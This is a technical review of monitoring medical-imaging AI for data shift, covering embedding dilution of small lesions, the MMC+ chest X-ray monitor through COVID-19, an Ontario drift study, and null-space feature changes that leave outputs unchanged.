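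The harm is not inevitable. In the blood-cell study, accuracy at identifying the source had almost no correlation with the drop in an encoder's performance (−0.09), though a relation would have been hard to find because the source could be identified almost perfectly with every encoder. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found encouraging robustness to stains and scanners, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

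De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone could cleanly remove information about the medical centre from an encoder's embeddings, because patients also differ between centres and the directions that encode the centre probably overlap with those that encode biology. They are responding to the argument that an encoder should represent the centres, since their images do differ, and that developers can remove this information later.

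Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten pathology encoders to suppress acquisition differences, which raised the average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. Every encoder's overall ranking on other pathology benchmarks also improved. Before fine-tuning, automatic clustering of Phikon-v2's Camelyon embeddings partly matched the hospitals and had no relation to tumour status. Afterwards, it largely matched tumour status and had almost no relation to the hospitals. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that a similar method raised the index of every encoder tested, towards about 0.9.

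This makes the encoders better for diagnosis but probably worse for detecting a new scanner, especially with a distance-based test. A laboratory that switched to the fine-tuned version for both purposes could stop getting some alarms without noticing. It could instead use the fine-tuned Phikon-v2 for its classifier and the original for monitoring, since both are public. Neither fine-tuning study measured shift detection, so it is unknown how much detection power keeping the original would preserve.

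## Small lesions missing from whole-image embeddings

A new scanner or stain alters the whole image, but an early lung cancer may appear on a chest X-ray as a single spot 4 to 8 mm wide. A 4 mm nodule covers about 0.01% of the image. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changes this small show up in whole-image embeddings.

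### The experiment

The five encoders were vision transformers with frozen weights. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on everyday photographs, RAD-DINO on about 880,000 radiology images using DINOv2's method, and BiomedCLIP and MedSigLIP on medical images paired with text. A frozen ResNet-50 trained with DINO served as a control with a different architecture.

The 492,724 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (112,120), the public MIMIC-CXR collection (243,324) and Emory University (137,280). Muthyala and colleagues used fewer images for the probes. For MIMIC-CXR, they trained on 49,998 images and tested on 11,072.

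Half the images were altered in one small place, and the rest were left clean. The alterations included tiny dots, lines and squares, blurred patches 4 to 64 pixels wide, a fine grid resembling scarred lung tissue, and a faint haze. Each image measured 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. For each encoder and alteration, a linear probe (here a logistic regression) was trained to tell altered images from clean ones by their embeddings.

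A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches and represents each patch by a vector. Its attention layers repeatedly mix information between these vectors and an extra one, the classification token, which comes to summarise the whole image. RAD-DINO, for example, resizes an X-ray to 518 by 518 pixels and cuts it into 37 × 37 = 1,369 patches. Muthyala and colleagues took three embeddings from the same run of each encoder:

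- the classification token, or MedSigLIP's equivalent summary
- the mean of all the patch vectors
- the mean of only those patches that overlap the alteration, which requires knowing where it is

The table gives the probes' AUROC on the National Institutes of Health images. The last column is each encoder's lowest local-patch score across the three alterations.

| Encoder | 4-pixel blur, classification token | 32-pixel grid, classification token | 64-pixel motion blur, classification token | 64-pixel motion blur, all patches | Local patches, lowest |
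|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.537 | 0.595 | 1.000 |
| DINOv2 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.611 | 0.620 | 0.999 |
| DINOv3 | 0.500 | 0.512 | 0.726 | 0.726 | 1.000 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.527 | 0.528 | 0.998 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.500 | 0.527 | 0.688 | 0.713 | 0.994 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.500 to 0.524 for the classification token, but in the detailed results MedSigLIP reached 0.604 on 8-pixel squares, and the best scores on 64-pixel motion blur were about 0.79. On the 4- and 8-pixel blurs, every encoder scored between 0.500 and 0.503 on all three collections, and the frozen ResNet-50 scored 0.500. The dots, lines and squares were detectable in the pixels, since a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to find them scored at least 0.93.

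The local patches' near-perfect scores for the smallest changes are hard to believe. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on just the 32-pixel window around the 4-pixel blur scored only 0.685. BiomedCLIP shrinks each X-ray to 224 pixels across, so that blur becomes less than one pixel wide, yet its local patches scored 0.998. When Muthyala and colleagues inserted 4-pixel changes after resizing, which made them larger relative to the image, neither the local patches nor the classification token detected them.

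One possible explanation is that the clean embeddings averaged all patches while the altered ones averaged only a few. The paper doesn't specify which patches represent a clean image. A few patches of lung differ from the average of a whole X-ray, so the probe could separate the two groups even if the embeddings contained no trace of the alteration. For 16- and 32-pixel changes inserted after resizing, the scores were 0.692 to 0.994 with local patches and 0.505 to 0.895 with the classification token. These scores still favour local patches, but by a smaller margin.

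### How averaging dilutes a local change

If an alteration moves one patch's vector by δ and leaves the other N − 1 vectors unchanged, the mean of the N vectors moves by only δ/N.

For RAD-DINO, N is 1,369. If δ is five times the standard deviation of that patch between images, the patch alone separates altered from clean images with an AUROC above 0.999. The mean over all patches moves by 5/1,369, or 0.0037, of that standard deviation. How well a probe can detect this shift depends on how much the mean varies between images. If patches varied independently, the mean's standard deviation would be 1/37 of a patch's, and the AUROC would be 0.54. But patches in one X-ray vary together, since a larger patient or a darker exposure affects most of them. If half of the variance is shared, the AUROC falls to 0.501.

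A change that covers K patches moves the mean by Kδ/N. A 64-pixel square has the area of about five RAD-DINO patches, so the same calculation gives 0.507. The measured scores are higher, perhaps partly because attention spreads a local change to other patches, as *SATOR* (2026) describes for three-dimensional scans. Attention can also weight patches unequally, so the classification token isn't a plain average. DINO-type training makes embeddings less sensitive to the augmentations it uses, which may also lower the scores for blur.

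Whole-image embeddings have a similar weakness on other kinds of image. *Patch-wise Retrieval* (2025) found that those from CLIP and DINOv2 worked well for finding large, centred objects but not small or off-centre ones. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), moving a dog from the centre of a picture to the edge removed "dog" from the most prominent concepts in CLIP's embedding. A plain average would not predict this, because the dog stayed the same size.

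A detector that used DINOv2's classification token on images of data from the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO missed every brief signal added to the data. Cirfeta (2026), in *Patch-Level DINOv2 Scoring for Gravitational-Wave Glitch Detection*, attributes this to dilution. However, the detector also missed a signal that covered more than 300 of the 1,369 patches, so dilution is unlikely to be the only cause.

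### Real lesions

Muthyala and colleagues also used ChestX-Det10, a set of 3,543 X-rays on which three radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. They trained probes to detect calcifications, nodules and masses, then split the test images for each lesion type at the median lesion size. Probes using the classification token did better on large lesions than on small ones in 14 of 15 combinations of encoder and lesion type. The largest gap was 0.243, for nodules with RAD-DINO (0.854 for large nodules and 0.611 for small ones).

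Another experiment tested whether the probes could distinguish the boxes from random regions of the same size in X-rays without that type of lesion. The ranges below cover the five encoders.

| Lesion | Median box, pixels | Share of image | Classification token | Local patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 28 × 28 | 0.07% | 0.658–0.811 | 0.900–0.975 |
| Nodule | 45 × 45 | 0.19% | 0.688–0.836 | 0.899–0.964 |
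| Mass | 147 × 147 | 2.1% | 0.562–0.862 | 0.948–0.991 |

Here the classification token did better on large lesions than on small ones in ten of the 15 combinations, by 0.108 on average. With local patches, the average gap in those ten was −0.013, as expected if dilution was the cause. But dilution should also make local patches help most with the smallest lesions, and the average gain was largest for masses (0.24, against 0.18 for calcifications and 0.17 for nodules). This could be chance, because the test set contained only 31 masses. Or the probes may have partly recognised lung tissue, because the random regions matched the boxes in size but not in position.

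Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn (2026) cite this work in *CANDOR* and report partly contrary results. For each X-ray with a finding, they compared its similarity to the five nearest X-rays with the finding and to the five nearest without it. Across 11 encoders, 28 to 46% of X-rays were closer to those without the finding, where chance is 50%. Across 12 findings, this rate had no detectable association with the finding's size. Using the mean of all patches instead of the classification token changed the rate by between −2 (better) and +8 (worse) percentage points, depending on the encoder.

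The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Several of the 12 findings are large, such as an enlarged heart, and averaging all patches also dilutes a local change. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did not test local patches. They found that masking lesions in retinal photographs barely changed RETFound's embeddings. The cosine similarity between original and masked images was 0.940 to 0.974, depending on the type of lesion, compared with 0.954 to 0.982 for an untrained network.

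### What chance performance means for a shift test

If the clean X-rays came from last year and the altered ones from this year, the probe would be a linear classifier two-sample test. A true AUROC of 0.5 means such a test raises an alarm no more often than its false-alarm rate. A hospital that ran this test on classification tokens would miss a small blurred patch even if every new image had one.

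A measured score near 0.5 could still hide a small effect that larger samples would reveal. To detect a given AUROC 80% of the time with a one-sided test at the 5% level, a hospital needs roughly this many held-out images on each side:

$$n\approx\frac{1.03}{(\mathrm{AUROC}-0.5)^2}$$

This gives about 1,800 images on each side for an AUROC of 0.524 and about 115,000 for 0.503. The 95% confidence interval for the frozen ResNet-50 on 4-pixel blur ran from 0.488 to 0.513. The experiment therefore can't rule out an AUROC of 0.513, which a test with about 6,100 images on each side would usually detect.

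Muthyala and colleagues did not run a kernel test such as MMD. A linear probe finds one direction along which old and new embeddings differ, whereas a Gaussian kernel can also detect changes in spread or shape. But MMD depends on similarities between embeddings, and the glaucoma results of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that with a fixed kernel it can miss information that a trained probe recovers. Trained classifiers detected glaucoma with an AUROC of 0.639 to 0.717, but with the median encoder, an image with glaucoma was as likely to be closer to an image without glaucoma as to another image with it.

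Real shifts can be harder or easier to detect than these. Every "new" image in the experiment had the alteration, but in practice the share of X-rays with a small nodule might rise only from 2% to 4%. Even a perfect nodule detector would then separate old images from new ones with an AUROC of only 0.51. But a scanner that blurs the whole image changes every patch, so averaging doesn't necessarily dilute the change. Patients with nodules may also be older or come from another clinic, and a test could detect those differences while missing the nodules.

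A blur that the monitor misses may do no harm. When Muthyala and colleagues altered the test images for classifiers that detect enlarged hearts, fluid in the lungs and lung lesions, the average fall in AUROC was at most 0.0013 for any encoder. These classifiers used the same embeddings, so a change that doesn't affect the embedding can't affect their predictions. But if that change is a real nodule, the classifier will miss it and the monitor will give no warning.

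### Testing patches

A monitor could compare patch embeddings instead, but it would need the lesions' locations. Muthyala and colleagues used the radiologists' boxes to choose the patches, so they treat their results as an upper bound. A lesion detector could supply the boxes, but a hospital that had one could count its detections without comparing embeddings.

Pooling the patches from all the images into one MMD test still dilutes the effect of a small lesion. If one patch per X-ray changes, only one in 1,369 of the new vectors differs. The test also needs far more memory and computation. For 2,000 reference X-rays, RAD-DINO's classification tokens take up about 6 MB and its patch vectors about 8.4 GB, and the number of pairs to compare grows almost 1.9 million-fold. The permutations must also keep each image's patches together.

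*Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a kernel that compares two images patch by patch. It aims to detect AI-generated pictures, in which small flaws may push patches in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. In the paper's model, averaging K patches shrinks any remaining trace of the flaws by a factor of K. The patch-by-patch kernel reached an average AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.865 for MMD on averaged patches. Patches of intermediate size worked best, because large ones dilute the flaws and small ones make the comparison noisier. The method scores single images and needs generated pictures for training, whereas a hospital rarely has examples of the next shift to train on.

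Some methods need neither a known region nor examples of the change. They store patches from reference images, measure how far each new patch is from its nearest stored one, and average the largest distances. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a version that averages the top 1%. Cirfeta averages the 68 largest of 1,369 patch distances and reduces storage by replacing the reference patches with 1,216 cluster centres. For a signal covering about 74 patches, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between scores with and without the signal was 0.963, where 1 is complete separation. Averaging only the top 15 lowered it to 0.807, so the method works best when the size of the change is known. A signal covering about 15 patches was undetectable at every setting.

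Like other outlier detectors, these methods would probably miss a rise in the share of X-rays with calcifications if the reference set already contained some. A model that learns which patches matter for each disease might detect the rise without boxes. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) presents such a model, CheXFound, for diagnosis rather than shift detection. Training it for a disease requires labelled X-rays, so a monitor built this way would cover only the lesions its developers had chosen in advance.

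## Monitoring a chest X-ray classifier through the COVID-19 pandemic

In most of the experiments so far, researchers created the shift by altering or resampling images. The COVID-19 pandemic changed which X-rays hospitals took, and this change served as a test for a monitor called MMC+. MMC+ compares each month of chest X-rays with a reference period and reduces the comparison to a single score.

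The developers retrieved 90,581 chest X-ray studies of adults at Massachusetts General Hospital, from July 2019 to June 2021. They trained a classifier on the first three months (12,478 images), used October to December 2019 as the reference set (14,936), and monitored the next 18 months (78,181). The classifier is a DenseNet-121, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and it outputs a probability for each of nine findings, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and air between the lung and chest wall (pneumothorax). To measure AUROC over time, the developers used a language model to extract the correct labels from radiologists' reports. They left out lung lesions because those labels were inconsistent, so we can't tell from this study whether the monitor would detect a rise in small nodules.

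### Three streams and one score

MMC+ tracks three streams of data:

- metadata, consisting of 17 recorded attributes such as the patient's age, the scanner model and the direction of the X-ray beam
- image appearance, represented by a 1,024-number embedding from MedImageInsight, Microsoft's encoder for medical images
- the monitored model's nine output probabilities

Every day, MMC+ compares the images from the past 30 days with the reference set. For attributes with categories, such as scanner model, it uses the Hellinger distance, which depends on how far the share of each category has moved:

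$$H=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_k\left(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{q_k}\right)^2}$$

For numbers and vectors, including the embeddings, it uses the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to turn it into the other.

Two random samples from the same period also differ by chance. To correct for this, MMC+ draws two random samples U and V from the reference set, each the same size as the new window W, and repeats this 20 times. With D as the distance, the corrected value is

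$$\psi=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{n=1}^{20}\left[D(U_n,W)-D(U_n,V_n)\right]$$

The second term serves the same purpose as the floor in the comparison of pathology encoders, but MMC+ subtracts it instead of dividing by it.

The components have different scales, so MMC+ standardises them before adding them up:

$$\mathrm{MMC+}=\sum_c\alpha_c\,\frac{\psi_c-\zeta_c}{\eta_c}$$

The developers compared each 30-day window within the reference set with the rest of that set. The mean of the resulting distances is ζ and their standard deviation is η. For the embeddings, ζ is 0.088 and η is 0.0023, so a month with an embedding distance of 0.111 is ten standard deviations above the mean.

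The weights α sum to one, and each stream gets a third, so that month's embeddings would add 3.3 to the score. Within the metadata, an attribute gets more weight if its distance correlated strongly with the classifier's AUROC across the reference windows. Only this step requires labels. An earlier version of MMC+ also weighted the embeddings and outputs by correlation.

The developers set the alarm threshold at 10. They derived it from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any quantity with a finite variance can exceed its mean by T standard deviations:

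$$P(\text{score}\geq T)\leq\frac{1}{1+T^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 1% gives T = √99, or about 9.95. This is very cautious, since a normally distributed score would exceed 2.3 only 1% of the time. But the calculation assumes that the reference set captures ordinary variation. Three months contain about 60 daily windows, but only three that don't overlap, and none from spring or summer. The true variation between months could be much larger than η indicates, so some caution is justified. An earlier account of MMC+ described 10 as the level below which performance had stayed consistent in the same data, so the choice of threshold may not have been fully independent of the results.

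### Why the encoder has to stay fixed

Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) trained their own encoder for *CheXstray*, the monitor that preceded MMC+. They used a variational autoencoder, which learns by compressing an image into a short vector, in this case 128 numbers, and then reconstructing the image from it. The training images came from PadChest, the Spanish collection of chest X-rays.

MMC+ replaced the autoencoder with MedImageInsight mainly for practical reasons. Training an autoencoder takes computing power and prepared data, and every new hospital would have to repeat the work. The MMC+ paper also describes the autoencoder as too limited to represent the complexity of medical images. MedImageInsight needs no local training, although a hospital still has to choose a reference period and recalculate the weights.

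Scores from different months are also comparable only if the encoder stays the same. Suppose an update doubled every number in the embeddings without changing anything else. The Wasserstein distance would double too, so an ordinary month would have a distance of 0.176 instead of 0.088. With the old values of ζ and η, this would be 38 standard deviations above normal and add nearly 13 to the score, enough to cause a false alarm.

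A real update would also rearrange the images relative to each other, which rescaling could not undo. After an update, the hospital would have to embed the reference images again, recalculate ζ and η, and recompute any past scores it wanted to compare with new ones. It could do this only if it had kept the images.

A hospital may also want to change the reference set while keeping the encoder. After a lasting shift, the developers recommend auditing the classifier, fixing it if necessary, and then recalibrating MMC+ on data from the audited period. When they recalibrated it this way, the score returned to its normal range. This happens because the score is now measured against the new data, so the hospital has to rely on the audit, not a low score after recalibration, to establish that the classifier works well.

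### March 2020

The score stayed steady for the first two months of 2020 and rose rapidly in mid-March, shortly after Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March. It then fluctuated but remained high until the data ended in mid-2021.

The patients and procedures had changed between the reference set and the monitored period. The share of images from inpatients rose from 14% to 28%, and the share from portable machines rose from 28% to 51%. In the emergency department, the score rose as sharply as it did overall. In an operating room at the outpatient centre, studies became less frequent, then stopped for 50 days, and there was no lasting shift when they resumed.

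To relate the score to performance, the developers defined a normal range for each finding as the mean AUROC in the reference windows plus or minus three standard deviations. The table shows how often AUROC stayed within that range.

| Finding | Score below 10 | Score 10 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 91% | 39% |
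| Other pleural findings | 98% | 49% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
| Oedema | 85% | 81% |
| Support devices | 100% | 84% |
| Pleural effusion | 100% | 89% |
| Pneumothorax | 100% | 100% |

The threshold missed some changes. AUROC for cardiomegaly was outside its normal range in 29% of windows without an alarm. Many alarms also occurred without an unusual change in AUROC, including 89% of those for pleural effusion. The developers therefore describe a high score as a sensitive but not specific sign of a change in performance. AUROC could also be unusual because it had improved, as it did for lung opacity from May 2020.

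The pneumothorax result offers limited reassurance because the reference set contained only 350 images with this finding, or roughly 115 in each 30-day window. AUROC varied widely between windows, which made the normal range so wide that even a large decline might have stayed within it.

Because the score never came back down, the table essentially compares the months before the outbreak with the months after it. Consecutive windows also share 29 of their 30 days, so hundreds of them provide much less evidence than hundreds of independent windows would. A rule that raised an alarm every day from late March 2020 would have produced a similar table. To show that the score tracks performance, the developers would need data from several shifts of different sizes, preferably at more than one hospital.

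### Front-to-back X-rays

The metadata provided the clearest explanation for a fall in performance. In a standard chest X-ray, the beam passes through the patient from back to front. For patients who can't stand, staff usually take the image from front to back. The heart is then further from the detector and casts a larger shadow, which makes it harder to judge whether the heart is enlarged (cardiomegaly). Front-to-back views rose from less than 20% of images to more than 40% by the middle of 2020, and AUROC for cardiomegaly fell markedly.

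A hospital could see this change in views by plotting one recorded attribute, without an encoder. It is somewhat unclear how much of the decline in AUROC the change explains, because the developers date it to about June, while most of the AUROC curves began to move in mid-March. Measuring AUROC separately for each view would show how much of the decline remained when the view stayed the same.

The combined score made almost no use of this information. View position has the lowest weight of the 17 metadata attributes, at 0.0008. The number of bits used to store each pixel has a weight more than 50 times as large. If front-to-back views rise from 20% to 40%, the Hellinger distance is about 0.156. With the published ζ of 0.0074 and η of 0.0042, this is 35 standard deviations above normal, but the weight reduces its contribution to about 0.03.

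This can happen because the weighting method can identify an attribute as important only if it varied with AUROC during the reference period. The mix of views was fairly stable in late 2019, so there was little evidence of how AUROC would change if the share of one view doubled. A hospital that uses such a score should therefore also plot each attribute separately, or give more weight to those radiologists already know are important.

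### The same pandemic in Ontario

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about performance using data from another hospital system. Their paper, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, covers 239,235 chest X-rays taken at Trillium Health Partners in Mississauga between 2016 and 2020. Their classifier predicts 14 findings. To test for shift, they joined its outputs to a 512-number vector from a pretrained autoencoder and ran MMD on the result.

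The test detected the arrival of the first COVID-19 wave and, after a delay, its end, while the average AUROC across findings remained relatively stable. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance, particularly average performance, is a poor proxy for data drift. When they simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, the average scores changed by less than 3%, but the F1 scores for individual findings were more sensitive. The Massachusetts results fit this pattern, because a decline for cardiomegaly and an improvement for lung opacity partly cancel out in an average.

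The two monitors also used different reference data. MMC+ always compared new images with those from late 2019. Kore and colleagues compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. This moving comparison detects recent changes, so it could detect the end of a wave as well as the beginning. But it can miss gradual change. If the share of portable X-rays rose by one percentage point a month, the moving comparison would show a difference of only about two points at any time, while a fixed reference set would show a difference of about 18 points after a year and a half.

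Kore and colleagues argue for monitoring inputs even when a hospital has labels. Suppose a classifier is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and a monthly audit checks 90 men and 10 women to match the hospital's patients. The audit finds an error rate of about 9%. If the patients become 90% women, the true rate rises to about 19%, but an audit that still samples 90 men and 10 women finds about 9%. An input monitor could detect the change in patients and alert the auditors to update their sampling plan.

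Another weakness of labels produced by software is that a shift may affect the labelling itself. Both studies extracted their labels automatically from radiologists' reports. If radiologists wrote differently about chest X-rays during the pandemic, some of the apparent change in AUROC could come from the labels rather than the classifier.

### What the embeddings contributed

All three streams in MMC+ rose in March 2020. The table of AUROC ranges covers only the combined score, so it can't show whether the embeddings helped detect anything that the metadata and outputs would have missed. To find out, the developers could run the monitor with and without the embeddings and compare which performance changes each version missed.

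Soin and colleagues tested a version of the score without metadata. They added children's X-rays, which came with no metadata, to a stream of adult images at a ratio of three to one, and later removed the adult images altogether. The score dropped sharply both times. However, this version still combined the embeddings with the classifier's outputs, and a sudden increase in children's X-rays is easy to detect.

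Kore and colleagues did test the outputs and the autoencoder's image vectors separately, using simulated changes in patients. The two together were usually more sensitive than the vectors alone. But the outputs alone were nearly as sensitive as the two together, so the vectors added little in these experiments.

This may reflect the choice of encoder. When Kore and colleagues added men to the new sample, the combined test's p-value fell below 0.05 only with 4,000 images on each side and a 40% addition. If half the original patients were men, that raises their share to 70%. Roschewitz and colleagues usually detected a gender shift of similar size with 250 new images and a self-supervised encoder. The two studies used different hospitals and test settings, so the encoder may not explain the whole difference, but Kore and colleagues' result is only weak evidence against embeddings in general.

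Neither study shows how much MMC+ gained from MedImageInsight. Microsoft developed the encoder, employs four of the people behind MMC+, and has applied for a patent covering aspects of the monitor. The code is public but the hospital's images are not, so outsiders can't rerun the pandemic experiment with another encoder.

### Distances or p-values

The developers of MMC+ also ran an MMD test like the one in Ontario on their own embeddings and outputs, and found its p-value volatile and hard to interpret. Soin and colleagues had already found p-values noisy and used the test statistics instead.

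One reason is that a p-value depends on the number of images as well as the size of the shift. Suppose the average of some feature moves by 0.05 standard deviations. With 500 images on each side, the expected z-score is 0.8, for a p-value of about 0.43. With 4,300, roughly the monthly average in Massachusetts, z is 2.3 and the p-value is about 0.02. A busy hospital could therefore get an alarm for a shift that a quiet one would probably miss, even if the shift is too small to matter at either. A distance corrected for sample size should be about the same at both.

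With small samples, the test can instead miss a real shift. Kore and colleagues compared two sets of 500 images, and the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they added 50% more men. Larger samples would help, but they note that a small provider may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

To help show whether a difference could be due to chance, MMC+ plots a range around each distance, equal to three standard deviations across the 20 random draws. The range widens when there are few new images, as it did for the outpatient operating room. But every draw uses the same new images, so the range doesn't fully account for chance variation in which patients came that month.

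MMC+ also uses statistical testing. Its threshold comes from a 1% limit on false alarms, which is the same kind of guarantee that a significance level gives. The limit applies to each window, and there are 365 windows a year, so up to three or four a year could exceed the threshold by chance even if the assumptions hold. MMC+ differs from an ordinary two-sample test mainly in that it compares the new data with normal variation between months. The ordinary test checks whether the distributions are exactly equal, which they almost never are over a long enough period.

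A hospital could combine the two approaches by testing whether the distance exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance, as Dolin and colleagues do for performance. A tolerance for embedding distance is hard to choose because a distance of 0.1 has no clinical meaning until someone has measured how the classifier performs at that distance.

### Monitors installed in hospitals

Many radiology AI tools have limited means of monitoring their performance, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*. Some recent projects have brought embeddings closer to routine use. For *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) installed a monitoring platform at two British hospital trusts and ran it on past chest X-rays. Several of these researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

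FAMOS embeds each X-ray with RAD-DINO and reduces the embeddings to 27 principal components. It then calculates Hotelling's T², which measures how far an image lies from the average after allowing for the spread of the data. At one trust, it flagged 78 of 898 images. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged images had quality problems, but their breakdown covers only 66 images, most of which had poor patient positioning.

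The number of flagged images provides little information about the data. The threshold comes from the 90th percentile of T² in resampled versions of the same 898 images, so the method will flag a little under 10% of almost any collection. The method also scores images one at a time, which could help staff find X-rays to retake but isn't a test for shift. There are no embedding results from the other trust because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted the embeddings. A hospital with such a policy also couldn't recompute embeddings for its older images after an encoder update.

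AuntMinnie's *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* describes another project, which uses embeddings to monitor a commercial tool that detects bleeding in the brain. The team retrained an existing vision-language model on reports and 4,648 head CT scans from its own hospital. The developers of MMC+ had wanted to avoid this kind of local training.

Other hospitals rely on simpler signals. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework from Stanford that covers system integrity, performance and impact. The Mayo Clinic has 17 of its own imaging algorithms in clinical use, and together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff there track the number of runs, technical failures, scan settings and patient demographics, according to *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), which does not mention image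 embeddings.

These simple measures have found real faults. Weekly runs of one algorithm fell to zero after someone changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. An embedding monitor placed after this routing step would have received no images to compare. Another algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, failed increasingly often during 2024. Cook and colleagues traced the failures to very large images and thin slices from a new type of CT scanner. They stopped sending the algorithm images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and began developing a new model to handle them.

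## When the monitoring encoder and the monitored model disagree

In Ontario, the pandemic triggered a shift alarm while the classifier's average AUROC stayed about the same. The opposite can also happen, when a model's predictions change but the monitoring encoder's embeddings don't. Together with the two cases of agreement, this makes four combinations:

| | Model's outputs unchanged | Model's outputs changed |
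|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The embeddings reflect a change that doesn't affect the model | The change affects both |
| No alarm | Nothing relevant changed, or neither registers it | The model responds to a change that the test misses |

Two features are enough to produce both kinds of disagreement. Suppose the first measures how cloudy the lungs look on an X-ray, and the second measures the brightness of the whole image. The monitored model uses only the first feature and predicts pneumonia when its value is above zero. In the reference set, that value always lies between −2 and −1, so the model never predicts pneumonia there.

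If a new scanner adds 3 to the second feature of every image, the images become brighter but the model's predictions stay the same. A monitor that tests both features still raises an alarm. If the scanner instead adds 3 to the first feature, that feature moves to between 1 and 2, and the model predicts pneumonia for every patient. An encoder that keeps only the second feature produces the same embeddings as before, so a test on those embeddings cannot detect the shift.

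Changed outputs are not necessarily wrong. A model that predicts pneumonia for every new patient would be correct if they all had it, but its predictions would be false alarms if the scanner had made healthy lungs look cloudy.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct. A perfect monitor would flag exactly the inputs outside that scope. Another network would probably have a different scope and so need a different monitor. But a test on a separate encoder's embeddings doesn't involve the monitored model, so it gives the same result for every model that receives the same images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) therefore treats the detection of unfamiliar inputs as a rough proxy for errors at best.

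### What a model's own embeddings guarantee

Most image classifiers first compute an embedding and then calculate their outputs from it. A monitor that tests this embedding has a guarantee that a separate encoder lacks. The guarantee uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same event A:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

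If the output is a fixed function of the embedding, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{output}},Q_{\text{output}})\leq\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{embedding}},Q_{\text{embedding}})$$

Any output event, such as "the model predicts pneumonia", has the same probability as the set of embeddings that produce it. The largest difference in probability over output events therefore can't exceed the largest difference over all sets of embeddings. If the distance between old and new embeddings is 0.05, the share of X-rays that the model labels as pneumonia can change by at most five percentage points.

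This bound doesn't hold for a separate encoder. In the example with the shift by (3, 0), the distance is 0 for the embeddings and 1 for the predictions, which is the largest possible gap.

Even for a model's own embeddings, the guarantee is weaker in practice. It concerns the true distance, which a hospital can't estimate reliably from a few hundred vectors of a thousand numbers each. The guarantee also applies only to the complete embedding. If the monitor keeps 64 principal components while the model uses all 1,024 numbers, the outputs are no longer a function of what the monitor tests. Finally, the bound limits changes in outputs but not in accuracy. A model could label the same share of X-rays as pneumonia every month while more of those labels are wrong.

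### Changing the features but not the outputs

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed changes to a classifier's embeddings that cannot affect its outputs. They used two public DenseNet-121 chest X-ray classifiers, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. The test images came from ChestMNIST, a reduced-size version of the National Institutes of Health collection.

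Each classifier turns an X-ray into an embedding h of 1,024 numbers. It then computes 18 raw scores, called logits, as z = Wh + b, where the matrix W holds the weights. Adding δ to the embedding changes the scores by Wδ, so a change with Wδ = 0 has no effect on them. The set of all such changes is the null space of W. To find one, Badea and colleagues took a direction v and removed the part that affects the scores:

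$$v_{\text{null}}=v-W^\top(WW^\top)^{+}Wv$$

Here Wv is the effect of v on the scores. Multiplying it by $W^\top(WW^\top)^{+}$, where + marks a generalised inverse, gives the smallest change in the embedding that has the same effect. Subtracting that change from v leaves a direction with no effect on the scores. In the two-feature example, W is (1, 0), and a change of (2, 3) raises the score by 2. The formula subtracts (2, 0) and leaves (0, 3), the harmless change in brightness.

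Only 11 of the classifier's 18 outputs were active, because the weights for the other seven, including nodule and mass, were practically zero. An embedding could therefore move in 1,013 of its 1,024 dimensions without affecting any output. A null space this large is normal for a classifier with many features and few outputs.

Badea and colleagues took the direction in which the reference embeddings varied most, adjusted it so that it had no effect on any of the 18 outputs, and added it to every test embedding. They did this at three strengths for each of two classifiers, giving six changes in total. The embedding test was an approximate MMD test on 64 principal components, with 200 altered and 200 unaltered embeddings. The output-based test compared the logits for five findings: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, effusion, consolidation and oedema.

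The embedding test detected all six changes, while the output-based test could not detect any because the logits were the same to about 13 decimal places. All 30 tests with other starting directions (components 1, 8, 32 and 64, or a random direction) gave the smallest possible p-value, this time with only the five logits held fixed.

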